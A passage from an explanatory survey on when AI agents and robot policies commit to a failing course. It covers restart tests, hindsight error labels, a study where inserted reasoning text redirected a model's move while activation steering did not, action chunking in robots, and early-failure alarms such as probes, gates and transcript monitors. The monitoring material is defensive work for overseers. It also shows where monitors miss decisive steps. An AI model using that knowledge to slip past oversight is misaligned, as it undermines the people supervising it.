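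Their study also shows that the test requires replayable runs and many continuations. They rebuilt each saved state by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the computer, and discarded the run if the output differed. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. It would not work for an agent that had sent emails or changed a live website. They began with eight continuations at regular intervals and added more where the success rate fell. To certify a point of no return, they needed, in effect, no successes in 24 continuations, which puts the true rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. Each failed run took 331 continuations on average, so the method can check an alarm after the fact but is hardly practical as an alarm itself.

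An agent may commit to an approach with little visible sign. In one of their cases, an agent was fixing a spacing bug in matplotlib, a plotting library. Nine of 32 continuations from the end of step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent searched for a different part of the code, on the theory that the spacing must be handled there, and none of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The search changed nothing on the computer. The agent made its first edit at step 23, and the first explicit sign of failure came at step 31 of 57.

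Across all 47 failed runs, 81% of the decisive steps only read something, compared with 75% of steps overall, and 6% were edits. A monitor that looks for risky actions would find nothing unusual about the decisive steps. At these steps, the agent changes how it interprets what it has read.

Other runs had no such moment. In a repair to sympy, a mathematics library, 6 of 8 continuations still succeeded after step 5, and the chance of success then fell gradually until the point of no return at step 28.

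The positions are also approximate. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves where they knew the answer, it found the exact decisive step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Each continuation had only the steps remaining from the original limit of 100, and 31% ran out. When the researchers gave continuations the full limit on ten runs, the decisive step moved more than three steps later in four of them. The median decisive step, 28% of the way through a run, may therefore be somewhat too early for an agent with more steps available.

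### Other tests that branch a run

There are still few direct tests on tool-using agents, and most are small or serve another purpose. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) ran one on travel planning. It kept the first k steps of a failed run, had a fixed model complete the plan, and took the largest k from which the model could still succeed as the point where the error locked in. Of 20 cases, the error locked in mid-run in 14, at the first step in 4 and at the last step in 2.

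In a separate check, 27 failed plans contradicted what the agent's tools had returned. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the right value earlier, and the wrong one first appeared when it assembled the final plan. An error can thus become hard to avoid well before anyone could identify it. But the same model continued every run, whichever agent had started it, so the test shows whether a capable successor could rescue the plan, and the original agent might have done worse.

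Commitment can be abrupt in puzzles. An unrelated paper with the same short title, *PIVOT* (2026), restarted a small vision-language model's failed attempts from a pivotal step identified by a solver. When the restart came one step later, the benefit of retrying collapsed in all five environments. One of them was Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

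*Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) reports a smoother decline. A language model continued from many points in 636 failed attempts, eight times from each point, and the chance that at least one continuation reached the right answer fell steadily as the starting point moved later in the attempt (rank correlation −0.79). This average doesn't show whether commitment is gradual, because it would also decline smoothly if each attempt's chance of success collapsed at a single step, but at a different step in each attempt.

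Sampling only the next action saves money, but how often that action varies is a poor guide to commitment, because an agent may open files in a different order on its way to the same edit. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) sampled the next action at 10 points in three coding runs. The action varied at five of them, with no clear trend from the start of a run to the end. To measure commitment, the continuations have to run long enough to reveal the approach, and there have to be enough of them. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) restores a coding agent's state and makes it try a different action, but uses only one alternative continuation at each selected step. That can serve as a training signal, but it is far too little to estimate a success rate.

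### Locating the decisive error in hindsight

Most evidence on where runs go wrong comes from people or models who read the transcript afterwards. In the largest such study of terminal agents, *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,184 failed runs by seven models, each working through three different agent programs. A language model drafted the labels, and two human annotators checked and finalised them. Half the runs contained their decisive error by step 7, were unrecoverable by about step 12 and showed visible signs of failure by about step 16. Runs in the whole dataset, including successful ones, averaged about 35 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a fifth of the way through.

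This is close to the 28% from the branching test, but the evidence is weaker. Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean only that they saw no recovery afterwards. Every failed run has such a point, even if the agent could have recovered with a little luck.

The choice of which error to label also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure, from the earlier step at which the run first went off course. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for the first mistake in 2,518 runs of software, computer-use and science tasks. The agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, so a first mistake is often not a commitment. Software agents often overlooked their errors but recovered because the environment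 exposed them, while computer-use agents noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this problem by labelling the first critical error that the agent never corrects. In one run, an agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" when it should have opened the list of years, and it was still struggling with the form at the 30-step limit. Yet it could presumably have opened the list at step 9, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their label does not prove the run was beyond recovery.

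Such labels often fail the branching test. Shen and colleagues measured the success rate just before and just after 95 steps that language models had marked as the first mistake. The rate did not drop at 64 of them. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. The two strongest judges also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

An error label assigned in hindsight marks where a reader sees a mistake, but the agent may have gone wrong somewhere else. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which studied reasoning without tools, restarting from just before the labelled error produced a correct answer at least once in somewhat more than a fifth of failed attempts. In the rest, either the model had already gone wrong earlier or the problem was too hard for it.

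Comparing runs requires no restarts and no judgement about what counts as a mistake. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns successful and failed attempts at the same web task wherever they pass through the same state, then looks for the first choice that puts a run on a path to failure. For most agents, that choice was usually to open the wrong item's page. Like the search in the matplotlib run, opening a page only reads information and looks harmless.

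Some approaches may be fixed before the agent sees the task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that an observer can tell within ten steps whether a coding agent starts by reading or by patching, and that this choice correlates with success. It also reports that agents keep the same habits on simple and complex tasks. An overseer could learn these habits from the agent's past runs.

However, agents do not always commit early. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes failure as a gradual drift away from the tools that successful runs use. Drift did less harm on longer tasks, which leave more room to recover. Agents also change direction far less often in coding than in online research, according to *Last Step Matters* (2026), so figures from software repair probably overstate how early a research agent settles.

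### The belief-action gap

An overseer who knows when an agent settles on a course of action may still not know how to change it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using a task simple enough that the best move was known at every step. The model gpt-oss-20b moved around a small grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and then chose one of four directions.

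The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. The preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning (a median of 49%), after six switches on average. It settled later than the tool choices that probes could decode before any reasoning. But in the 753 cases where the text stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

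The "belief-action gap" measures how badly a move fits what the model appears to know:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

The researchers calculate the expectation from a probe's estimate of where the agent is and whether it has the key, and they infer the values from the agent's choices. If the best move is worth 1.2 and the agent makes one worth 0.9, the gap is 0.3. The average gap fell from 0.47 for moves forced before any reasoning to 0.27 for moves made after reasoning, although the probe located the agent less accurately after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings the action into line with the available information without making the model's representation of the grid more accurate.

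That conclusion is tentative because the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning, when guessing among four directions would get about 25%, and 45% afterwards. Part of the shrinking gap may come from values that fit the later moves better. Three individual failures are easier to interpret. In each, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved into the wall anyway.

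The attempts to change the model's choice matter more for oversight. The researchers could predict quite well how decided the model was from its activations near the end of the reasoning. Steering those activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering equally strongly in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases. As with Dalton's addition problems, a different intervention might have worked, but a monitor that can read a decision from the activations should not be expected to reverse it by changing them.

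Changing the text of the model's reasoning worked far better. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it favoured the move from that decision, with an average probability of 60–67%, over its original move, at 13–17%. They also inserted a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if its confidence in its eventual move was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when that confidence was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The inserted sentence named the alternative and appeared as the model's own reasoning, so a reviewer's comment might have less effect.

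## Finding how long a robot policy is bound to a motion

A coding agent normally sees the result of each command before issuing the next, but most current robot policies issue a batch of motor commands and carry them out without observing the results. An engineer sets the length of the batch, so finding how long this commitment lasts takes no restarts or probes. It is harder to tell whether the robot also settles on one approach for the whole run.

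### Acting in chunks

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It predicts a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk, and the robot executes all or part of it before the model processes a new image. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the number of commands the model predicts from the number the robot executes. For example, a model might predict 50 commands, of which the robot executes four and discards the rest. VLAs predict chunks largely because big models are slow. A robot that takes 30 commands a second needs a new one every 33 milliseconds, and one prediction usually takes longer than that.

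Many VLAs generate chunks the way a diffusion policy does. They start with random numbers, called noise, and refine them over several steps, often ten, until the numbers form a motion that suits the image. In principle, different noise can produce different motions from the same image, such as reaching for a cup with the left hand or the right.

"Commitment" can therefore mean two things for a robot. Within a chunk, the robot is bound to its motion because it ignores new images. This period is set by design and lasts between about a tenth of a second and two seconds in the studies below. Across a run, the robot may keep pursuing the same object, grasp or route even though it could change course at every new chunk. An overseer can look up the length of a chunk, but needs evidence to know whether the robot will keep the same approach in the next chunk.

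### How long an event waits

Suppose a cup tips over while the robot is moving. The robot can respond only after the model has captured another image and finished a new prediction. Lu and colleagues derive how long this takes. Let L be the time for one prediction and E the time the robot spends executing actions from each chunk. Many robots compute the next chunk while they finish the current one, so the model captures an image every E seconds. If the cup tips just before a capture, the response takes only L. If it tips just after a capture, the model does not see it for almost E, and the response takes L + E. The cup is equally likely to tip at any moment in this cycle, so

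reaction time ~ Uniform(L, L + E), with a mean of L + E/2

With an execution time of two seconds and a prediction time of 0.1 seconds, the reaction time ranges from 0.1 to 2.1 seconds and averages 1.1 seconds. It exceeds one second in 55% of cases. Halving the prediction time lowers the average only to 1.05 seconds, while halving the execution time lowers it to 0.6 seconds. If the robot stands still during each prediction, the cycle lasts L + E, or 2.1 seconds, so the reaction time ranges from 0.1 to 2.2 seconds and averages 1.15 seconds.

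The formula assumes that the model responds correctly to the first image that shows the event, so real reactions may take longer. A supervisor's new instruction is delayed just as long if it has to pass through the model, but a stop signal sent straight to the motors avoids this delay.

Lu and colleagues measured the prediction times of two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on a fast graphics card (RTX 4090) and a cheaper one (RTX 4060). From these they calculated the average reaction time when the robot executes as few actions per chunk as the hardware allows:

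| Model and card | Robot pauses to predict | Robot predicts while moving | FASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 170 ms | 130 ms | 112 ms |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 622 ms | 470 ms | 372 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 237 ms | 180 ms | 78 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 799 ms | 600 ms | 229 ms |

The first actions in a chunk are easier to predict than the later ones, so FASTER, the paper's own method, completes the first action in a single refinement step and sends it to the robot while the model refines the rest. The differences matter in fast tasks such as table tennis, where the version of π0.5 that paused to predict did not respond to incoming balls at all.

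### When looking more often makes a robot worse

A robot would react fastest if it looked again after every action, but this can make it much less competent. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a team's entry in the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a Stanford competition in household tasks. The team's policy at first made a new prediction at every time step and averaged the overlapping predictions, and it succeeded in roughly 30% of navigation tasks. When it instead executed 50 actions, about two seconds of motion, before looking again, it succeeded in 100%.

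The post attributes the improvement to the policy's lack of memory. Halfway through a doorway, the policy might judge from the current image that the door was closed, try to open it again and collide with it. A policy that looks less often has fewer chances to make this mistake. But the change also removed the averaging, which could itself have caused failures, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right leads into the obstacle. The post doesn't report the number of trials, and the team's overall score in the competition was 1.78%, so the 100% is weak evidence about household tasks in general.

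Being committed to a motion for two seconds did not commit the robot to a task. The post describes it carrying a box to the garage and leaving without putting the box down.

In better-documented experiments, an intermediate length works best. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran π0.5 on a real robot arm at 30 commands a second. Across four tasks, such as flipping a mug and stacking cubes, average success was 27.5% when the arm executed five actions between observations, 67.9% with ten, 79.2% with 15 (half a second) and 73.3% with 20.

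In LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, π0.5's average success fell from 97.6% to 93.5% to 74.5% as the chunks it executed in full grew from 10 to 15 to 20 actions. Small errors build up while the robot acts without new observations, and the longer chunks may also have been harder to predict. Finding the best length therefore requires testing the particular robot and task. Similarly, the value of persistence for Kinny and Georgeff's simulated agents depended on how fast their world changed.

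### Letting the situation set the length

A robot moving through empty space can safely go longer without looking than one lowering a mug onto a hook. Several methods therefore choose a new length for each chunk.

A3, the method Chen and colleagues propose, tests whether the model's predictions are consistent. The model draws eight candidate chunks from the same image. A3 works out the path along which each would move the arm, groups similar paths, and takes the most central chunk of the best-supported group as a draft. The model then predicts each action in the draft twice more, once with the actions on which the candidates agreed more closely held fixed, and once with all the earlier actions held fixed. An action passes if both new predictions stay within a set distance of the draft, and the robot executes the draft up to the first action that fails.

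On LIBERO, A3 kept π0.5's success rate at about 98% while raising the average number of actions executed from 6.3 to almost 10. On the real arm, its success rate averaged 84.6%, compared with 79.2% for the best fixed length. The entire gain came from hanging a mug on a hook, where success rose from 35% to 60%, or five more successes in 20 attempts. Success was the same on two other tasks and slightly lower on cube stacking.

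Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, object that agreement between actions is the wrong thing to measure. Different movements can lead to the same result, while nearly identical movements close to an object can lead to different ones. Their method, CA3C, compares consequences instead. It draws three candidate chunks and uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change under given actions, to imagine the result of each. For every future step k it computes

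U(k) = D(k) / M(k)

where D(k) is the average squared distance of the imagined scenes from their mean, and M(k) is their average squared distance from the present scene. U(k) is thus the share of the predicted change on which the candidates disagree.

Suppose a single number describes the scene and is now 0. If the three candidates lead to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, then D is 0.007, M is 1.007 and U is below 0.01. If a few steps later they lead to 1, 2 and 3, then D is 0.67, M is 4.67 and U is 0.14. CA3C compares a straight line with one that bends upwards at some step, and uses the bent line only if it fits the rise of U enough better to justify the extra complexity. The robot executes the candidate whose imagined future is closest to the average. If there is a bend, it executes that chunk up to the bend. Otherwise it executes the whole chunk, which had ten actions in these experiments.

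On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and starting positions, CA3C raised π0.5's success rate from 88.1% to 93.5%. But the comparison policy always executed five actions of each chunk, and raising that number to eight or ten gave 92.9%. Adapting the length without choosing between candidates gave 91.3%, lower than either of those fixed lengths. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from executing more of each chunk, and little from adapting the length to the situation. The adaptive version chose the full ten actions in 68% of its decisions. Li and colleagues point out that no fixed length was best in all four groups of tasks, though they tested the fixed lengths on only half as many runs. On a real robot, CA3C succeeded in 72 of 100 runs and the original policy in 67, a difference that could easily be chance.

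A model can also learn from experience how long to commit. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on puzzles, without a robot. Each time it looks at the puzzle, the model chooses its moves and decides whether to make one, two, four or eight before looking again. It fails if it has not solved the puzzle after a fixed number of looks, 15 for sliding puzzles and six for Sokoban. This limit penalises constant checking, and reinforcement learning teaches the model when a check is worth using one of its looks.

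In one Sokoban example, a version that always makes four moves between looks miscounts its pushes and drives a box into a corner on the third move, before it looks again. The adaptive version looks right after the one risky push, then makes longer runs of safe moves and solves the puzzle. In both kinds of puzzle, PACE tended to make more moves between looks as it neared the goal.

PACE solved 60.9% of the sliding puzzles, compared with 45.3% for the best fixed length. In Sokoban, it solved 35.9%, compared with 32.8%. All the reported Sokoban rates are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test set had 64 puzzles and that PACE solved two more. The evidence for adapting the length is therefore good for sliding puzzles, where every move is reversible, but weak for Sokoban, where a mistake can be permanent.

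Simply asking a model to choose its own length is unreliable. GPT-5.6-Terra, which had no such training, solved 57.8% of Sokoban puzzles when it chose the length, versus 43.8% at the best fixed length. On short text-based science tasks, choosing the length lowered its success rate from 58.2% to 46.3%.

None of these rules measures whether a motion is a good idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that A3 cannot detect a prediction that is stable but wrong. When they heavily blurred π0.5's images, A3 still executed 8.1 of 10 actions on average, although a third of the runs failed. A long chunk is poor evidence that a run is going well, so an overseer needs a separate failure detector.

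### How one of several motions wins

The length of a chunk sets how soon a robot can change its motion, but whether it does depends partly on how the policy chose that motion.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that the starting noise rarely determined which way a simulated robot pushed a block, though one would expect it to. The robot had to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees. Pushing clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well, and the training examples contained both in equal numbers. The researchers trained ten policies that differed only in their random training seed. On average, each policy pushed in its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs. The preferred direction varied from policy to policy, so the task itself did not determine it.

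The noise had little influence on the choice. From 256 noise samples, a trained policy produced motions that matched only 2.6 different training examples on average. A mathematically ideal version of the same process, built directly from the training examples, produced motions that matched 174 and used both directions.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to training, which pairs each motion with random noise. Noisy versions of clockwise and anticlockwise motions often look alike, so the policy learns an average response to them, and a small accident of training makes it favor one direction. Pairing each motion with similar noise instead reduced how often the policy chose its preferred direction from 97.6% to 65%. On a real humanoid robot that had used only one arm, the same change led it to use both arms equally often, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100%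 to 90% on the other.

Training has in effect fixed such a policy's motion before the run begins. An overseer could learn that motion from earlier runs, just as one could learn a coding agent's habits. But the policy may have no alternative left if something blocks the motion.

Noise still affects how a robot carries out a motion. In *ε̃*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave three VLAs the same noise with many different images and instructions, and the noise pushed the motion in much the same direction each time. That direction closely followed the average of the noise over the steps of the chunk (cosine similarity between 0.87 and 0.98), and reversing the sign of the noise tended to reverse the push. A small shift can knock over a stack of cubes. When Lee and colleagues removed the average and trained π0.5 to respond alike to opposite noise, its success rate on a real robot rose from 40%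 to 68%. Their measure captures deviations from the average motion, so the results are compatible with a policy that nearly always chooses the same motion.

A policy can also carry a motion over from one chunk to the next. *Real-time Iteration Scheme for Diffusion Policy* (Duan, Yin and Kragic, 2025) starts only the first prediction from pure noise. Each later prediction starts from the previous chunk. The method drops the action the robot has just executed, repeats the chunk's final action to keep the length the same, and refines the result in a few steps. The motion chosen at the start therefore tends to persist, although the robot sees a new image before every action. In simulation, the method substantially reduced computation, with about the same overall performance.

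Their explanation of why it helps also fits the doorway collisions. A policy that starts from fresh noise each time may alternate between two reasonable motions and complete neither. Starting close to the previous motion makes a switch less likely, but it also makes useful switches harder. Duan and colleagues had to scale down the command that opens or closes the gripper because a few refinement steps might otherwise fail to reverse it. Their design shows that a robot can look constantly and still hold to a motion, so short chunks don't prove that it will change course when it should.

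### Steering the plan instead of the motion

Some policies represent the choice explicitly. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, added a small component to the VLA π0 that samples a plan, such as which of two identical cubes to pick up. The part of the model that generates motions then receives this plan and the current image.

Cercola and colleagues used a classifier to nudge a model's plan towards the requested cube while the model was generating it. They also applied a similar nudge directly to the action chunk of a comparable model without plans. Steering the plan raised the share of runs that followed the request from 48% to 94%, but steering the actions brought no reliable gain. They suggest that this is because a plan represents the choice in a few numbers, whereas an action chunk spreads it over many commands.

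Naming a cube in the language instruction also had almost no effect on which one the robot picked up. But the robot lifted a cube in 50% of runs with that instruction, compared with 33% when its plan was steered. Steering the plan therefore made the robot better at choosing the specified cube but worse at lifting cubes. All the experiments were in simulation.

A plan influences the robot only if the image does not already determine the choice. In a test with the newer π0.5, the researchers first trained the plan component on the model's habitual behaviour, which the scene largely determined. Steering towards opposite choices then shifted the robot's behaviour by only 19 percentage points. The shift was 65 points when the training examples instead showed both choices in identical scenes.

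In the same study, researchers hid the target object partway through a run and compared a robot that kept its earlier plan with one that inferred a new plan from each obscured image. Keeping the plan worked much better, and it also beat the original π0 by up to 36 points and the adapted model without a plan by up to 28. The advantage vanished when the object stayed visible or was hidden late. A robot can therefore be right to keep its plan when it can no longer see the target, and a monitor that forced it to reconsider then could do harm.

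### Steering at different times in a run

*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when to steer a robot during a run. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. From 24 earlier runs of a task, labelled as successes or failures, it selects the feature whose pattern of rises and falls best separates the two groups. In a new run, it tracks that feature and changes the feature's activation only if two checks pass. The support check requires enough history for a meaningful comparison with the earlier runs. The failure check requires the pattern to look more like the failures than the successes.

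SteerAct raised π0.5's average success from 69.0% to 77.7% on nine simulated two-armed tasks, and from 31.1% to 52.2% on three real tasks. The larger gain on the real robot came from steering the part of the model that processes the images and the instruction. Steering the part that generates actions gave only 33.3% success. This fits the results on plans, where the place of the intervention also mattered, and those of Okcu and colleagues, who could change a language model's move far more easily through its reasoning text than through its activations just before the move.

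To test the timing, Zhou and colleagues ran several versions on eight further simulated tasks, with 200 runs per task:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| No steering | 23.6% |
| Steering only after 10 decisions | 24.6% |
| Steering only after 20 decisions | 24.9% |
| Neither check | 22.4% |
| Failure check only | 23.1% |
| Support check only | 29.9% |
| Both checks | 36.1% |

Moving the start from decision 10 to decision 20 made a difference of four runs in 1,600. Steering without any checks did slightly worse than leaving the robot alone. The large gain came from using the robot's own history to decide when to steer.

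These results do not show how the value of a correction changes over a run, because two delays are too few and the version with both checks differs from the delayed versions in more than its starting time. It can start at a different point in each run, leave some runs uncorrected, and stop once the pattern no longer resembles a failure. The strength and direction of the steering also change during the run.

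Among the robot studies discussed here, SteerAct comes closest to varying the time of an intervention over whole runs, but none of them applies the same correction at many points in the same run. In the experiment with hidden objects, the researchers varied when the robot lost sight of the target, not when it received help.

A direct test would resemble the restarts that Shen and colleagues used for coding agents. Researchers would restart a failed simulation run from each saved point, with and without the same correction, such as the name of the right cube, and compare the robot's success rates. The chunk length would limit how precisely the test could locate the point of no return, because a robot that executes two seconds of motion at a time cannot use a correction until its next prediction. The test would be much harder on a physical robot, because nobody can return a dropped cup and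 a moving arm to exactly the same state.

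## Building an alarm that fires early

Restarting a run hundreds of times can show where an agent committed, but only once the run is over, whereas an alarm has to work from a single unfinished run.

Engineers usually build an early alarm in four steps. First, they choose a signal to monitor, such as the agent's activations, its transcript or a robot's planned motions. Second, they collect finished runs, label each one a success or a failure, and train a scorer to predict the label from the first part of a run. Third, they set the score above which the alarm goes off. Finally, they measure the monitor's drawbacks, such as the computation it uses and the good runs it interrupts.

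The labels determine whether the alarm predicts failures or detects them. Suppose a robot drops a cup ten seconds into a run. If the labels mark the whole run as a failure, the scorer learns to predict failure, because it has to tell this run from a successful one while the robot is still holding the cup. If the labels mark only the time after the drop, the scorer learns to detect a failure already under way. A prediction gives people more time to act, but they can't yet see the failure it warns of.

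### A signal in the first round

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most fully developed early alarm for software agents. Its purpose is to save computation by stopping runs that are going to fail. The study used three small language models in two simple environments. In TextCraft, the agent makes an item by following recipes, and in WebShop, it finds and buys a product that fits a request. Each pairing of model and environment produced 800 runs. A round consists of one action and the environment's response, and runs were limited to 20 rounds in TextCraft and ten in WebShop.

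The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds. Each probe uses the activations at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run will fail. For comparison, they also trained a scorer on behaviour alone, using the probability the model gave to the words of its action, how much it had written and how many error messages it had received.

The behaviour scorer was barely better than guessing in round 1 and became informative only around rounds 3 and 4, when more than a third of the runs had already finished. The probes generally did as well in round 1 as the behaviour scorer did in any round. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the probe's AUROC in round 1 was 0.86, though such a high early score may partly reflect how hard the task is.

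The first round was not informative in every case. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the AUROC was 0.59 in round 1 and rose to 0.90 by round 3. For Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, the probe was close to chance until after round 2. The behaviour scorer was also deliberately crude, so a careful reader of the transcript might have done better than it did.

An alarm in the first round leaves up to 19 rounds before the end of the run in TextCraft and nine in WebShop. Nobody marked where these runs went wrong, so the lead time before the mistake is unknown.

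### Why repeated checks add up

Ruan and colleagues placed a "gate" after each of the first six rounds. A gate stops the run if the probe's score is above that gate's threshold. A run that would have succeeded has to pass every gate it reaches, so the small risks of wrongly stopping it add up.

Success recall is the share of runs that would succeed if left alone that the whole system lets finish. It can't be calculated from each gate's performance alone, because it also depends on whether the gates would stop the same runs. Suppose 100 runs would succeed if left alone, and each gate lets 98 of them through. With two gates, 98 runs finish if both gates would stop the same two, but only 96 finish if they would stop different ones. With six gates, between 88 and 98 finish.

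Ruan and colleagues searched for the best way to divide the risk of stopping successful runs among the six gates, rather than planning for the worst case. Guaranteeing a success recall of 95% in the worst case would limit each gate to stopping at most 0.83% of successful runs, which would leave little room to stop failing ones.

Each gate has a recall budget, the minimum share of successful runs it must let through. The researchers set each threshold so that the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on this share meets the budget. Passing 95% of the successful runs in a sample is therefore not enough to meet a budget of 0.95. If 57 of 60 pass, for example, the true share could plausibly be as low as 88%. If the sample is too small for any threshold to meet the budget, the gate stops nothing.

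The search covers six budgets for each gate, from 0.85 to 1, where 1 switches the gate off. That makes 6⁶, or 46,656, combinations. The researchers simulated each combination on a separate set of tasks, kept those whose success recall exceeded the target by at least two percentage points, and chose the one that saved the most tokens. They then tested it on the remaining 60% of tasks, and repeated the procedure with 20 random splits.

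The savings below are shares of all the tokens the agents would have generated:

| Environment and model | Best single gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
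| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

Using several gates brought the largest relative gains in the two WebShop cases where the probe got little information from the first round. The scorer behind these figures combined activations with behaviour, but activations alone did just as well. Behaviour alone did worse, saving 9.9% of tokens at 95% recall for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, compared with 41.6% for the probe.

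The largest savings also involve losing a lot of good work, since a success recall of 90% means stopping one in ten runs that would have succeeded. That may be acceptable if a stopped run only needs to be retried, but much less so if a user is waiting for the result.

### How many runs a guarantee takes

A search over 46,656 combinations can easily select one that did well by luck. The two-point margin reduces this risk but does not remove it. In a separate check on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, success recall fell below the target in up to 12 of 20 splits without the margin and in at most 4 with it.

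A formal guarantee requires fresh data. The operator freezes the gates and applies them to new runs, looking only at those that succeed when left alone. If the true success recall were ρ, the chance that all n of these runs pass every gate would be ρⁿ. To claim a recall of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, the operator needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 successful runs. A target of 0.98 takes 149, and 114 successes can support a target of at most 0.974. These numbers assume that the gates stop none of the runs. If they stop even one, a target of 0.99 takes 473.

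Only successes count toward certification, so certifying a weak agent takes many runs. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 attempts. At that rate, collecting 299 successes would take about 1,350 runs. The gates also saved this agent only 2.4% of tokens at the 95% target, because they had few successes to calibrate on and so stopped few runs.

The same arithmetic limits the individual gates. Ruan and colleagues set the thresholds on a fifth of the tasks, or 160 runs, so no gate could support a budget of 0.99, and a budget of 0.98 would have required nearly every run to succeed. In practice, the search's only options were budgets of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, or switching the gate off. This probably helps explain why giving all six gates the same budget saved almost nothing.

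The rules behind the savings in the table have not been certified, and many would be unlikely to pass certification at their own recall target. The test is designed so that a rule whose true recall is exactly 90% fails a 90% certificate at least 95% of the time. An operator who wants the guarantee has to set the rule's target above the recall being certified and accept smaller savings.

The labelled runs cost something too. The number of later runs needed to recover that cost is

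cost of the data / (saving per run − monitoring cost per run)

If an operator has to generate all 800 runs and monitoring adds no overhead, a 45% saving makes up for them after about 1,800 later runs, and a 17% saving after about 4,700. Existing logs would lower these numbers, but Ruan and colleagues did not measure the overhead of extracting activations from a live system.

### When stopping a run pays for itself

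Users of a closed model cannot read its activations. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small external monitor that needs only the transcript and leaves the agent unchanged.

The monitor uses language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on runs from 4,867 coding tasks. It checks a run at step 5 and every three steps after that. At each check, it receives the step number and the last three actions with their results, and estimates the probability that the right label is "abort" rather than "continue" or "deliver". In training, every excerpt from a failed run was labeled "abort", so the monitor learned to predict failures as well as detect them. The main version averages the scores of five fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

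StopLoss handles repeated checks more simply than a search over gates. Liang and colleagues took the highest score from each successful calibration run, since one high score is enough to end a run. They then set a single threshold that would have stopped at most 5% of these runs. GPT-5.6 Luna had 90 successful calibration runs, so its threshold was just above the fifth-highest of these scores and would have stopped four runs.

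They tested the monitor on software repairs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using SWE-bench Verified and part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. At step 5, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.65 in all four settings. That is well below Ruan and colleagues' best probes, but the tasks were harder and the monitor had only text to work with. The resulting alarms behaved very differently:

| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs kept | Failed runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
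|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

To work out when an alarm pays, let g be the share of the agents' running costs that it avoids, m the monitor's own cost as a share of those costs, and r the share of successful runs it stops. Then

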